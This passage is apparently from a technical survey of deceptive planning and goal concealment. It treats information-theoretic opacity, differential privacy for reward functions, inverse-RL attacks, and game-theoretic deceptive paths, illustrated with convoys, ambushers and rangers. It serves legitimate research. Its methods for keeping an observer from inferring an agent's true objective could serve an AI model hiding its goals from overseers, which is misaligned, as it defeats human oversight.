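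$$I(G;\hat G) \le I(G;O).$$

An observer's guess can't carry more information about the secret than the behaviour does, provided the guess depends on the secret only through the behaviour (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). This holds even if the observer discards suspected decoys, runs inverse reinforcement learning or simulates the defence repeatedly.

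An observer can lose information when it processes its data, however. The two deception-aware observers that Chirra and colleagues built discarded most of their data, which could lower the limit on what they might learn but not raise it. When an observer fails, little information may have leaked, or the observer may have failed to use most of what did.

The inequality limits only what an observer can learn from the behaviour itself. A poacher who walks to the quarry and finds no animals has another source of information, as does an ambusher who obtains the convoy's random draws. If the convoy feints on 80 per cent of journeys, its behaviour leaks 0.28 bits, but its behaviour together with the day's draw leaks the whole bit. Further journeys with the same secret also give the observer more behaviour to learn from, so a bound for one journey does not hold for a year of them.

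### From bits to mistakes

An ambusher cares about being right, not about bits. *Fano's inequality* connects the two. If there are $n$ possible secrets and the observer's guess is wrong with probability $p_e$, then

$$H(G \mid O) \le H_2(p_e) + p_e \log_2 (n-1),$$

where $H_2(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as two steps that would settle the observer's remaining doubt. The observer first asks whether the guess was right, which resolves $H_2(p_e)$ bits of uncertainty. If it was wrong, $n-1$ secrets remain, and choosing between them takes at most $\log_2(n-1)$ more bits.

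Since $H_2$ is never more than one bit, a simpler form follows:

$$p_e \ge \frac{H(G \mid O) - 1}{\log_2 (n-1)}.$$

Suppose an agent has five possible goals, and two bits of entropy about its goal remain after an observer has seen its behaviour. The observer's error rate in guessing the goal is then at least $(2-1)/\log_2 4$, or 50 per cent, however skilled the observer is and even if they know the algorithm.

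Entropy alone can't give a better guarantee. An observer who assigns a probability of one half to one goal and one eighth to each of the other four has two bits of uncertainty and is wrong exactly half the time. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the general result that the right-hand side of Fano's inequality is the largest conditional entropy compatible with a given error rate. A particular defence may do better than the guarantee. If the behaviour rules out one goal and leaves the other four equally likely, the entropy is also two bits, but the observer is wrong 75 per cent of the time.

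Even a small leak of information can make the observer much more accurate. Five equally likely goals have an entropy of 2.32 bits, so an agent that leaves the observer with two bits of uncertainty has leaked only 14 per cent of the total. Yet the observer's error rate may have fallen from 80 per cent, the rate for a blind guess, to 50 per cent.

The simple form fails when the secret has only two values, such as a north bridge and a south bridge, because $\log_2(2-1)$ is zero. Another common version divides by $\log_2 n$ instead, which avoids the division by zero but only shows that the error rate is at least some number that is zero or negative. Both versions replace $H_2(p_e)$ with its maximum of one bit, and for a two-valued secret $H_2(p_e)$ is all there is on the right-hand side. Scarlett and Cevher recommend keeping it, which gives

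$$p_e \ge H_2^{-1}\big(H(G \mid O)\big),$$

where $H_2^{-1}$ returns the error rate between 0 and one half that has the given entropy. The convoy that feints on 80 per cent of journeys leaves 0.72 bits, which corresponds to an error rate of at least 20 per cent. The informed ambusher's error rate is exactly that.

An observer who always picks the most probable secret is wrong with probability at most $H(G \mid O)/2$, where the entropy is in bits.

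### Hiding a position from unreliable sensors

A system has *opacity* if an observer cannot infer a secret from what they see of it. The older, qualitative definition requires only that another explanation remains possible, even if the observer can be 99 per cent sure of the secret. Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, measure opacity by conditional entropy instead. Their observer knows the agent's policy and how the environment responds to actions, but cannot see the actions and detects the agent's position only through unreliable sensors. The secret is either where the agent started or whether it ends in one of a set of secret places.

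The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ H(G \mid O)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}.$$

This method maximises the entropy of the observer's belief, whereas MEIR, under the same constraint, maximises the entropy of the agent's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise this conditional entropy directly, because it is not a sum of rewards for separate steps. A late sensor reading can change what all the earlier ones imply. Shi, Bu and Fu therefore calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the observer's belief after a given sequence of readings, and repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises the entropy. A multiplier on the reward rises while the agent earns less than the required reward and falls when it earns more.

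Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a version of this procedure converges to a local optimum, so a better policy may exist. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. In one of their experiments, a run produces 13 readings, each with six possible values. This allows about 13 billion sequences, so they estimate the entropy from a sample.

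They also show that an agent can hide better if it remembers what it has done. In their example, an agent has two steps. At each step it can wait at the start or leave, and if it leaves, it moves to one of two places with equal probability and stays there. Each place has a sensor that detects the agent with probability one half at each step. The observer wants to know whether the agent ends up in the first of these places.

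If the agent leaves immediately, the sensor has two chances to detect it, and the observer's uncertainty averages 0.25 bits. Waiting one step before leaving gives the sensor only one chance and raises the average to 0.5 bits. This plan requires memory, because the agent is in the same place at both steps but has to act differently. Without memory, it must leave with the same probability at each step. The best probability is about 0.45, which gives 0.41 bits. For the agent with memory, Fano's inequality guarantees only that the observer's error rate is at least 11 per cent. The actual rate is 25 per cent, because the observer is certain in half of all runs and has to guess between two equally likely answers in the other half.

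Both studies tested their methods on small grids, with a minimum reward of 0.3. The 2024 experiment ran for ten steps with four sensors, each of which detected an agent in range 90 per cent of the time. The 2025 experiment ran for 12 steps with five sensors that worked 70 per cent of the time. The last column below shows the result of applying the full form of Fano's inequality to the reported entropies.

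| Secret | Study | Highest possible entropy (bits) | Entropy left (bits) | Guaranteed error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent ends in a secret place | Shi, Bu and Fu | 1 | 0.930 | 35 |
| Which of four corners it started from | Shi, Bu and Fu | 2 | 0.329 | 4 |
| Whether it ends in a secret place | Shi, Udupa and colleagues | 1 | 0.888 | 31 |
| Which of three cells it started from | Shi, Udupa and colleagues | 1.58 | 1.01 | 23 |

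Shi, Bu and Fu describe 0.930 bits as revealing little, since the maximum is one. At that value, the informed observer is wrong between 35 and 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The starting corner was much harder to hide, because each corner led to different sensor readings. By the companion inequality, the observer names the right corner at least 83 per cent of the time. For the three starting cells, the simple form of Fano's inequality would have guaranteed an error rate of only 1 per cent instead of 23.

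Acting at random was a poor substitute. Shi, Bu and Fu compared their agent with one that received a bonus for the entropy of its actions, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. However large they made the bonus, the observer's uncertainty about the final position stayed below 0.4 bits, and with larger bonuses the agent no longer earned the minimum reward. In another experiment, Shi, Udupa and colleagues hid how far an agent had progressed through a four-stage task. The observer was wrong 38.4 per cent of the time with their method, and about 20 per cent of the time with the entropy bonus. Their agent had learned where the sensors were ambiguous, which the entropy bonus does not reward.

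These results are less encouraging for an agent that wants to hide its reward function. In the experiments on the final position, the agent partly controls the secret, because it can make its final position hard to guess by ending in a secret place about half the time. Rangers, however, can't move the animals. In the two-step example, an agent that never leaves the start leaks nothing, but the remaining entropy is zero because the observer knows in advance where the agent will be. For a fixed reward function, $H(G)$ does not depend on the policy, so raising the remaining entropy always means leaking less.

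In the work of Shi, Udupa and colleagues, the noise comes from sensors that miss the agent, and *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (2025) goes further by letting a masking agent choose which readings to withhold. An observer who sees every step knows the agent's final position, so the conditional entropy of that position is zero. For that observer, any remaining uncertainty about a reward function has to come from how the agent chooses to act.

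The same mathematics could still apply, though neither study tries this. A designer could list a finite number of candidate reward functions and treat the label of the real one as a hidden, unchanging part of the starting state. Hiding the starting state would then hide the reward.

### Limiting the odds for every behaviour

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when rare leaks are severe. Suppose a convoy behaves identically for both bridges, except that on one journey in a hundred it drives straight to its destination in plain sight. The leakage is only 0.01 bits, but an ambusher who sees that journey knows the destination for certain.

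*Differential privacy* rules out such cases or limits how often they occur. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a reward function and produces a policy or some behaviour. It is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of *neighbouring* reward functions $r$ and $r'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(r) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(r') \in S] + \delta.$$

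The designer decides which reward functions count as neighbours. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. If the two bridges count as neighbours, the convoy that gives itself away once in a hundred journeys satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

When $\delta$ is zero, no behaviour is more than $e^\epsilon$ times as likely under one reward function as under its neighbour. Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on belief:

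$$\frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r' \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid r)}{P(o \mid r')}\cdot\frac{P(r)}{P(r')} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\frac{P(r)}{P(r')}.$$

With $\epsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, watching can at most triple an observer's odds. An observer who starts with even odds between two neighbours can reach odds of at most three to one, a probability of 75 per cent. If a convoy feints on a quarter of its journeys, the observer can reach exactly that limit. Knowing the algorithm and its settings doesn't raise the limit, because the formula already uses the true probabilities of each behaviour. Prior knowledge still matters, and an observer who starts at 90 per cent can reach 96 per cent.

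Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea to the reward function. They add normally distributed noise to every entry of the reward table and then compute the best policy for the noisy table. Every later step uses only the noisy table, so the guarantee also covers the policy, the behaviour and anything an observer infers from the behaviour. This property is called *immunity to post-processing*, and it is differential privacy's version of the data-processing inequality.

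Suppose the rangers use this method for the waterhole, ridge and quarry, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The poachers again know the values but not which place has which. Benvenuti and colleagues call two reward functions neighbours if they differ in one entry by at most $b$. For $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The rangers draw the noise once and then go every morning to the place with the highest noisy value. That place is the waterhole with probability 0.42, the ridge with probability 0.33 and the quarry with probability 0.25.

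Poachers who see the rangers at the waterhole every morning can therefore be only 42 per cent sure that it is the best place, and will be no surer after ten years. Under MEIR, by contrast, patient poachers eventually learn the whole ranking. But the protection lowers the rangers' average reward to 0.58, only 17 per cent of the way from random patrols to the best policy, and one time in four they end up guarding the quarry for good. If they draw new noise every season to avoid that, each draw gives the poachers another clue.

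### Which reward functions are neighbours

The guarantee directly compares only neighbouring reward functions. A chain of neighbours can connect two that are further apart, but each link multiplies the permitted odds by $e^\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = \ln 3$ and $b = 1$, swapping the values of the waterhole and the quarry takes two links, because it changes two entries by 1 each. The limit on the odds is then nine to one, or 90 per cent for an observer who began with even odds. With $b = 0.1$, the same swap takes 20 links and the limit is about 3.5 billion to one, which is no protection.

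In a larger park, the number of links can also grow because the reward table has an entry for each move, so changing the value of one square changes the entry for every move into it. With four such moves, the limit for $\epsilon = \ln 3$ is 81 to one even when the value changes by no more than $b$. Benvenuti and colleagues met a similar problem with teams of agents, where one agent's reward appears many times in the team's joint table. With ten agents and $\epsilon = 1$, noise on the joint table needs a standard deviation of 66,174, but a standard deviation of 2.5 is enough if each agent adds noise to its own table.

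Chirra and colleagues object to differential privacy mainly because neighbours may rank all policies in the same order. They usually will if $b$ is much smaller than the differences between places. An observer who can't tell such neighbours apart may be unsure whether the waterhole is worth 1 or 0.95, but can still learn that it is the best place.

This problem depends on the scale of the rewards. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019), which proposed the method that Chirra and colleagues tested as DQFN, defines two reward functions as neighbours if no entry differs by more than 1. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every reward function is a neighbour of every other, so the guarantee covers the ranking too. When rewards run from 0 to 100, it covers only small adjustments. A designer can shrink the rewards to fit between 0 and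 1, but the noise is then larger relative to the differences that the agent needs to detect.

Benvenuti and colleagues deliberately preserve part of the ranking by advising designers how to choose rewards so that the most valuable and most dangerous entries probably keep their places after noise is added. This makes sense for a robot that must avoid hazards, but it also lets an observer see what the robot is seeking and avoiding. They report that privacy with $\epsilon = 1.3$ can reduce the reward by as little as 5 per cent. With $\delta = 0.01$, that setting requires noise with a standard deviation of about $2b$. If noise of that size reduces the reward so little, the differences that matter to the agent are probably much larger than $b$, and an observer may be able to see them too.

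### What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from noisy policies

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested differential privacy by attacking it. They trained agents with eight private algorithms on 24 Frozen Lake maps, half of them five cells wide and half ten. Some algorithms added noise to the estimated values of states or actions, and others added it to the updates of a neural network. They used eight values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 10, as well as no noise, and repeated every experiment ten times.

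The observer knew the map's dynamics and the agent's exact policy. It looked for a reward function that made this policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin, preferring ones with small entries. Prakash and colleagues measured the distance between the recovered and real rewards in four ways, including the number of cells where the recovered reward had the wrong sign.

The distance showed no consistent decrease on any of the four measures as $\epsilon$ grew and the noise weakened, though it should have shrunk if the noise had protected the rewards. The distances were also similar to those without noise. The choice of learning algorithm made more difference. Value iteration, which computes the value of every state from a known map, gave the least protection, and deep Q-networks gave the most. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making a policy private does not make its reward function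 private.

A weak attack would produce the same flat result. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise in each step of value iteration had a standard deviation of about 2,080, which should far exceed rewards of any ordinary size. A policy that depends almost entirely on noise contains little information about the rewards, and by the data-processing inequality no attack can recover more than the policy contains. An observer who does equally well with and without such noise may therefore be learning very little in either case. However, some of the recovered maps did show an obstacle or a group of valuable cells in the right place, which is some evidence against a weak attack.

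Another result suggests a problem with the experiment. In two examples with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the recovered reward for each state had a variance between runs of only about $10^{-19}$. Fresh noise in each run should have changed the policy and therefore the recovered rewards. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the runs may have repeated the same noise. Alternatively, the attack may have returned rewards close to zero whatever the policy was. They considered experimental error but thought it unlikely to explain their findings.

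Their distance measures are another weakness, because they compare rewards entry by entry and not by how the rewards rank policies. Chirra and colleagues used a stronger IRL method and a better measure. They report that MM hides the reward better than Wang and Hegde's noise, though the best version of MM was only slightly ahead.

Both experiments used a naive observer, which treated a policy computed from noisy values as an honest attempt to maximise the real reward. An informed observer would instead simulate the noise for each candidate reward function. Differential privacy also limits what this observer can infer, but the strength of that limit depends on how neighbours are defined.

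## Deception when the observer expects it

Limiting what an observer can learn does not necessarily limit the harm they can do. An ambusher may change all their plans because of a fraction of a bit of information, or may learn the agent's destination too late to act on it. Game theory measures deception by its effect on the observer's decisions, and it assumes that the observer plans for deception as carefully as the agent does.

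Suppose a convoy goes to a north bridge on 60 per cent of its journeys and to a south bridge on the other 40 per cent. It first drives 2 km to a crossroads. From there, a direct road of 6 km leads to each bridge, and a middle road of 5 km ends 2 km from both bridges. Each bridge is 8 km from the start by the direct road and 9 km by the middle road. For every kilometre the convoy drives, the ambushers can post one more person at either bridge. They see which road the convoy takes before they choose a bridge, and nobody can change bridges later. The convoy wants to meet as few ambushers as possible.

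### Why plans against a fixed observer are unstable

Naive ambushers guess the convoy's destination from its distance to each bridge. The middle road keeps the convoy equally close to both, so the ambushers rely on their prior beliefs and post all five people at the north bridge. The convoy should therefore take the direct road when it is going north, meeting 8 people instead of 9. When it is going south, it should take the middle road, meeting only the two people who arrive during the last stretch.

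But now every convoy on the middle road is going south. Ambushers who realise this will post everyone at the south bridge, and a southbound convoy will meet 7 people. Northbound convoys should then switch to the middle road, where they would meet only 4, and southbound ones should switch to the direct road. The ambushers would then have to reverse what they infer from a convoy's choice of road again, and so on.

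Deceptive planners usually plan around a fixed observer, which Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) call one-sided optimisation in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*. For example, *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) takes the observer's predictions as given and finds the most deceptive policy by linear programming. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still uses this approach. It lets a team of agents change its decoys and style of deception as it moves, but the observer remains passive and assumes that every agent takes an optimal path.

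### Equilibrium with a secret

A *Bayesian game* is a game in which at least one player has private information. Here, the agent's secret is drawn at random from a prior that both sides know, and only the agent sees the result. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each side and a set of beliefs for the observer. At every stage, each side must do the best it can, given what it knows and the other side's strategy. The observer's beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the strategy the agent uses, including its feints. The version that Rostobaya and colleagues use does not restrict the observer's beliefs after moves that the agent would never make under its strategy.

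The observer in such an equilibrium is an informed observer. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the agent's equilibrium strategy also guarantees a limit on its average loss, whatever the observer does. The convoy could publish its strategy, keeping only the destination and the random draws private, and no ambusher could post more people in its way, on average, than at equilibrium.

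### The observer's rule

The game that Rostobaya and colleagues study has the same form as the convoy's, on any network of roads with two possible goals. They call the agent the Attacker and the observer the Defender. Their solution starts from a simple rule for the observer. Let $c_t$ be the shortest distance to the likelier goal from any point that the agent has visited so far, and let $w_t$ be the length of the road it has just taken. The observer commits the next $w_t$ units of resources to the likelier goal with probability

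$$p_t = \frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w_t},$$

and otherwise to the other goal. The observer thus rewards only new progress towards the likelier goal. If the agent retreats and then covers the same ground again, the second approach counts for nothing.

The convoy drives 2 km to the crossroads and gets 2 km closer to the north bridge, so both people go north. It then drives 5 km along the middle road and gets 4 km closer, so the next five people go north with probability 0.8.

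An agent heading for the likelier goal can't beat this rule. The expected resources waiting there are

$$\sum_t w_t\,p_t = \sum_t (c_{t-1} - c_t) = c_0,$$

because the intermediate distances cancel and the last one is zero. That total is the length of the shortest route, whatever route the agent takes. A northbound convoy meets 8 people on the direct road, and on the middle road it meets 2 + 4 + 2, which is also 8 on average. If the observer had known the destination from the start, the convoy would have met 8 as well.

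### Three phases of a deceptive path

The agent with the less likely goal takes whichever path is best against this rule. Rostobaya and colleagues divide that path into three phases, any of which can be missing:

- In phase I, every step is new progress towards the likelier goal, and the observer commits everything there.
- Phase II begins when the observer might first commit something to the less likely goal, and ends after the last step on which they might still commit something to the likelier one.
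- In phase III, the observer commits everything to the less likely goal.

For a southbound convoy, the phases are the road to the crossroads, the middle road and the final 2 km.

The observer has reason to randomise in phase II only if it considers the two goals equally likely. An observer who thought 60 per cent of the convoys on the middle road were going north would send everyone north. The agent with the likelier goal must therefore lower the observer's belief in that goal to one half. It follows the deceptive path to the end of phase I. Then, with probability $b_2/b_1$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the prior probabilities of the likelier and the less likely goal, it continues to the end of phase II before turning off. Otherwise it takes the shortest route to its goal from where it is.

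With priors of 0.6 for north and 0.4 for south, a northbound convoy takes the middle road with probability two thirds. Of 100 convoys, 60 are going north, and 40 of these take the middle road. All 40 southbound convoys take it too, so an ambusher who sees a convoy there has only an even chance of guessing its destination. The pooling is partial because the other 20 northbound convoys reveal their destination at the crossroads.

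### Who gains from deception

Only the agent with the less likely goal benefits. A southbound convoy meets 3 ambushers on average, one from the middle road and two from the final stretch, compared with 8 if they had known where it was going. A northbound convoy does no better than if it had driven straight to its destination and the ambushers had known where it was going.

Northbound convoys expect to meet 8 people whether or not they take the middle road, so they gain nothing themselves by taking it two thirds of the time. They do it to give southbound convoys cover. Someone planning all the journeys would arrange this, but separate drivers who cared only about their own trips might not, and the southbound convoys would then lose their cover.

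The rule also implies a formula for the size of the benefit. Every kilometre that isn't new progress towards the likelier goal adds to the resources at the other one. Working out the best path for the less likely goal then gives a saving of

$$\max\ (x - e_1 - e_2),$$

where $x$ is the distance from the start to a possible fork, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the extra distances that an agent must travel to each goal if it passes through that fork. Sharing a road is useful only while it is longer than the detours it causes. The end of the middle road gives 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, which is the difference between 8 people and 3, whereas the crossroads would give only 2. If the agent starts between the two goals, so that any useful step towards one is a step away from the other, the saving is zero.

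Rostobaya and colleagues measure the effect of deception by the *value of information*, which is the share of the payoff that the observer loses by not knowing the secret:

$$\text{VoI} = \frac{\bar U - U}{\bar U}.$$

Here $\bar U$ is the expected amount of resources at the real goal when the observer knows which goal is real, and $U$ is the expected amount when the observer does not. For the convoy, $\bar U$ is 8 and $U$ is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so the value of information is 25 per cent. It would be 31 per cent if the bridges were equally likely, and only 6 per cent if nine convoys in ten went north. A southbound convoy would still face 5 fewer people, but southbound journeys would be rare.

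### Results on grids

Rostobaya and colleagues give an example on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and the same priors, 0.6 and 0.4. The agent with the likelier goal takes its two paths with probabilities of one third and two thirds. This agent meets an average of 15 units of resources against the equilibrium observer. Since the average over both goals is 11.4, the agent with the less likely goal must meet an average of 6.

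They also tested an observer who uses a standard goal-recognition model and commits each unit to whichever goal looks more probable. This observer had 15 units waiting at the less likely goal, but only 8.33 at the more likely one. The average was 11, about 3.5 per cent less than the equilibrium observer achieved.

The standard observer is more vulnerable than that small gap suggests, because the agent was not trying to exploit them. The convoy's equilibrium strategy keeps naive ambushers to an average of 6 people, exactly what better-informed ambushers would achieve. If the convoy knew the ambushers were naive, it could send all its northbound journeys by the direct road and cut the average to 5.6, but it would give up its protection against anyone who was not naive.

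In a larger study, Rostobaya and colleagues generated 200 random 20 × 20 grids at each obstacle density, from 0 to 40 per cent of cells. They compared equilibrium paths with two older kinds, both planned against the standard goal-recognition model: *ambiguity*, which keeps both goals plausible, and *exaggeration*, which heads towards the decoy. The equilibrium paths deceived best, followed by ambiguity. On open grids, the standard observer did as well as the equilibrium one. More obstacles reduced the average value of information but increased its range, because an obstacle can either lengthen the shared part of the paths or make them split early.

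No path can beat the equilibrium path against the equilibrium observer, so the experiment could only show how far the other paths fall short of it. The comparison also disadvantages the older methods, because they minimise a measure of the observer's belief rather than the resources at the real goal.

### When more ambiguity is worse

A more ambiguous route is not always better. In the seven-by-seven grid with the lake and two bridges, for example, suppose the convoy goes to the west bridge on 60 per cent of journeys and the ambushers can post one person for every step it takes. If they knew the destination, the convoy would meet 9 people. The naive ambushers in the table judge the destination by distance and use the prior to break ties, while the informed ones know which route the convoy takes to each bridge.

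| Routes | Average number met, naive ambushers | Average number met, informed ambushers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest, forking south of the lake | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shared round the west side, forking at the lake's north-west corner | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Shared round the west side, forking midway between the bridges | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Round the side of the wrong bridge, then back | 4.8 | 12.2 |

If the convoy's possible routes split midway, the ambushers get the least warning of its destination in the worst case. But the convoy still meets as many ambushers as if it had announced its destination, because the detours give them time to post more people, which cancels the benefit of confusing them. Going round by the wrong bridge works best against ambushers who don't know the defence, but very badly against those who do. In equilibrium, the routes split at the north-west corner, and westbound convoys make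 no detour.

Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, call deception *purposeful* if the agent uses it only when doing so improves its own result. In their game the observer moves and the agent stays put, the reverse of the usual setup. The agent knows which of several assets is real and reinforces one asset at each step. The observer moves across a grid, watches where the reinforcements go and tries to reach the real asset.

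In Pan and colleagues' 4 × 4 example, one asset is real with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. If the unlikely asset is real, the agent makes its first reinforcement there with probability 0.71. If the likely asset is real, the agent still makes its first reinforcement at the unlikely one with probability 0.16. An observer who sees a reinforcement at the unlikely asset raises the probability that it is real from 0.2 to 0.53. On the path traced in the example, the agent then behaves the same way whichever asset is real, until the observer reaches a square that forces a choice between the assets. At a probability of 0.53, both choices are equally good for the observer.

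The useful belief here is the one that leaves the observer indifferent, which need not be the most uncertain one. The two are the same in the convoy's game but differ slightly in Pan and colleagues' game, because the payoffs at its two assets are different. Deception improved the agent's expected score in that game by 19 per cent, from −20.6 when the observer knew the real asset to −16.68.

Pan and colleagues also tested an honest agent, which always reinforced the real asset. It too scored −16.68 against the equilibrium observer. When the observer was allowed to respond, the score fell to −20.6 because the first reinforcement revealed which asset was real. A test against a single fixed observer can therefore miss this weakness, even if that observer plays an equilibrium strategy.

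### Observers who get in the way

The ambushers in these games affect the convoy only when it arrives. Other observers can intervene during the journey, for example by blocking a road. The 2025 planner whose parameter $\alpha$ describes how much inefficiency the observer expects was designed for this case. Here the value of information measures how much a path would help the observer choose an intervention, and the agent prefers paths that help little. This improves on hiding for its own sake because the agent need not hide clues that would not change what the observer does. But the observer's model of the agent is still fixed, so the planner does not account for an observer who expects such paths.

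In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026) let the observer raise the cost of roads while the agent is travelling, and solve for an equilibrium. In their example, the agent has two possible goals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its average cost is 14.51, compared with 19.6 when the observer knows the goal, which gives a value of information of 26 per cent.

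The agent now randomises whichever goal it has. With the likelier goal, it takes its own best route 89 per cent of the time and starts along the other route 11 per cent of the time. With the less likely goal, it imitates an agent with the likelier goal 81 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in the likelier goal rises from 60 to 62 per cent if it sees the opening of that goal's route, and falls to 46 per cent if it sees the other opening. The observer has to choose which roads to obstruct before the routes diverge. In the 2025 game, only the agent with the likelier goal randomises.

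In another version of this game, the observer also has a secret, which is the set of roads it can obstruct. When only the agent had a secret, that secret reduced the expected cost by 22 per cent, averaged over the observer's possible abilities. When both had secrets, the agent's secret reduced it by only 9 per cent. The agent had to put part of its effort into guarding against what it did not know, and its routes became less deceptive.

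When only the observer had a secret, they hid their abilities at first by doing less damage than they could. The agent's belief about those abilities stayed at its prior of 80 to 20. Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika contrast this with work that treats a 50 to 50 belief as ideal.

### Testing the premises

The guarantee for the agent depends on the game being zero-sum. That is plausible for a convoy and its ambushers, but less so for rangers and poachers, because a poacher wants animals and gains nothing when rangers waste time. Games that are not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy no longer limits what the agent can lose to an opponent who deviates from the equilibrium.

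*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier game with neither zero-sum payoffs nor a prior. The agent walks across an open grid to collect bananas from one of two piles, while the observer eats from the piles. The observer does not know how likely each pile is to be the agent's target, and maximises the number of bananas it eats from the target pile in the worse of the two cases.

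In the equilibrium they found, the agent takes a shortest path and starts with all the steps that bring it equally close to both piles. In one example, the agent lost 4 bananas this way. It lost 5 when it took the revealing steps earlier, and 6 when it headed for the decoy first. A step towards the decoy can save at most one banana later, but it adds a step to the way back, during which the observer eats another from the real pile. Without a prior, the agent therefore still benefits from ambiguity but never from exaggeration.

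However, if the piles are equally far away and the observer has eaten nothing yet, the agent saves half a banana for each ambiguous step, whichever pile is real. So the rule that only the less likely goal gains comes from the prior, and does not hold for every observer who expects deception.

Under the 2025 rule's common prior, the observer needs to know only which goal is likelier, but the agent needs the exact probabilities to choose how often to continue on the deceptive path. Suppose the convoy still sent two thirds of its northbound journeys along the middle road when only half of its journeys went north. Informed ambushers would realise that 60 per cent of the convoys on that road were going south and would post everyone there. The convoy would then meet about 6.2 people on average, instead of the 5.5 it could have achieved.

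The restriction to two goals is partly computational. The 2025 method is fast because the observer cannot affect the agent's movement, and because anything the observer commits to one goal is unavailable for the other. The observer can therefore back the more probable goal at each step without planning ahead. Pan and colleagues' linear program handles any number of goals, but it needs variables for every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the game. With four moves for one side and two for the other, there could be about a billion histories after ten steps. The number of possible secrets also becomes a problem when the secret is something like a reward function, which might take thousands of values.

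*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) draws on results for games in which one side has a secret. At any point, that side never needs to randomise between more actions than there are possible secrets, so a convoy with two possible destinations needs at most two actions. This work goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who showed that in some repeated games the informed player should reveal the secret gradually. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) applies such results to a simplified football match-up and works out from which positions, and given which beliefs of the defender, the attacker should make random deceptive moves.

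When a game cannot be solved exactly, an approximate solution may be enough. Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika start with one simple strategy for each side and solve the resulting small game. They then repeatedly add each side's best reply from the full game and re-solve, until neither side could gain more than a chosen amount by changing its strategy. They prove that this takes a finite number of rounds. The agent's guarantee then holds to within that amount, but only for the payoffs and priors the designer specified.

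## Observers who watch many times

The equilibrium in the convoy's game covers a single journey, but convoys may travel every week and rangers patrol every day. Past destinations mainly help an ambusher who does not yet know how the convoy deceives. But if the secret stays the same, as the value of the rangers' land does, every patrol adds evidence about it, even for an observer who already knows the defence.

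### How small leaks add up

Suppose rangers guard two valleys, only one of which has animals, and poachers think it is equally likely to be either. Every morning the rangers visit the valley with animals with probability 0.55 and the empty one with probability 0.45. A poacher who sees one patrol learns 0.007 bits and guesses right 55 per cent of the time.

To see how quickly this adds up, let $p(o)$ and $q(o)$ be the probabilities of an observation $o$ under the two secrets. The best an observer can do is choose the secret that makes the observation more probable, which is wrong with probability

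$$p_e = \tfrac12\sum_o \min\big(p(o),\,q(o)\big).$$

The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

$$p_e \le \tfrac12\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \sum_o \sqrt{p(o)\,q(o)}.$$

The sum $\rho$ is the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they never overlap. The probability of a series of independent observations is a product, so for $n$ observations the coefficient is $\rho^n$. For the rangers, $\rho = 2\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 0.995$. The error is below 1 per cent once $\tfrac12\rho^n \le 0.01$, which requires

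$$n \ge \frac{\ln 50}{-\ln\rho} \approx \frac{3.912}{0.005025} \approx 779.$$

About 780 patrols, or a little over two years, are therefore enough. *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (Jolad, Roman and colleagues, 2012) also gives a lower bound on the error, $\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^{2n}}\big)$, so no observer could reach a 1 per cent error with fewer than 322 patrols. A poacher who only counted visits would need about 540.

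| Probability of visiting the valuable valley | Patrols that no observer can do without | Patrols that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 192 |
| 0.55 | 322 | 779 |
| 0.51 | 8,071 | 19,557 |
| 0.50 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

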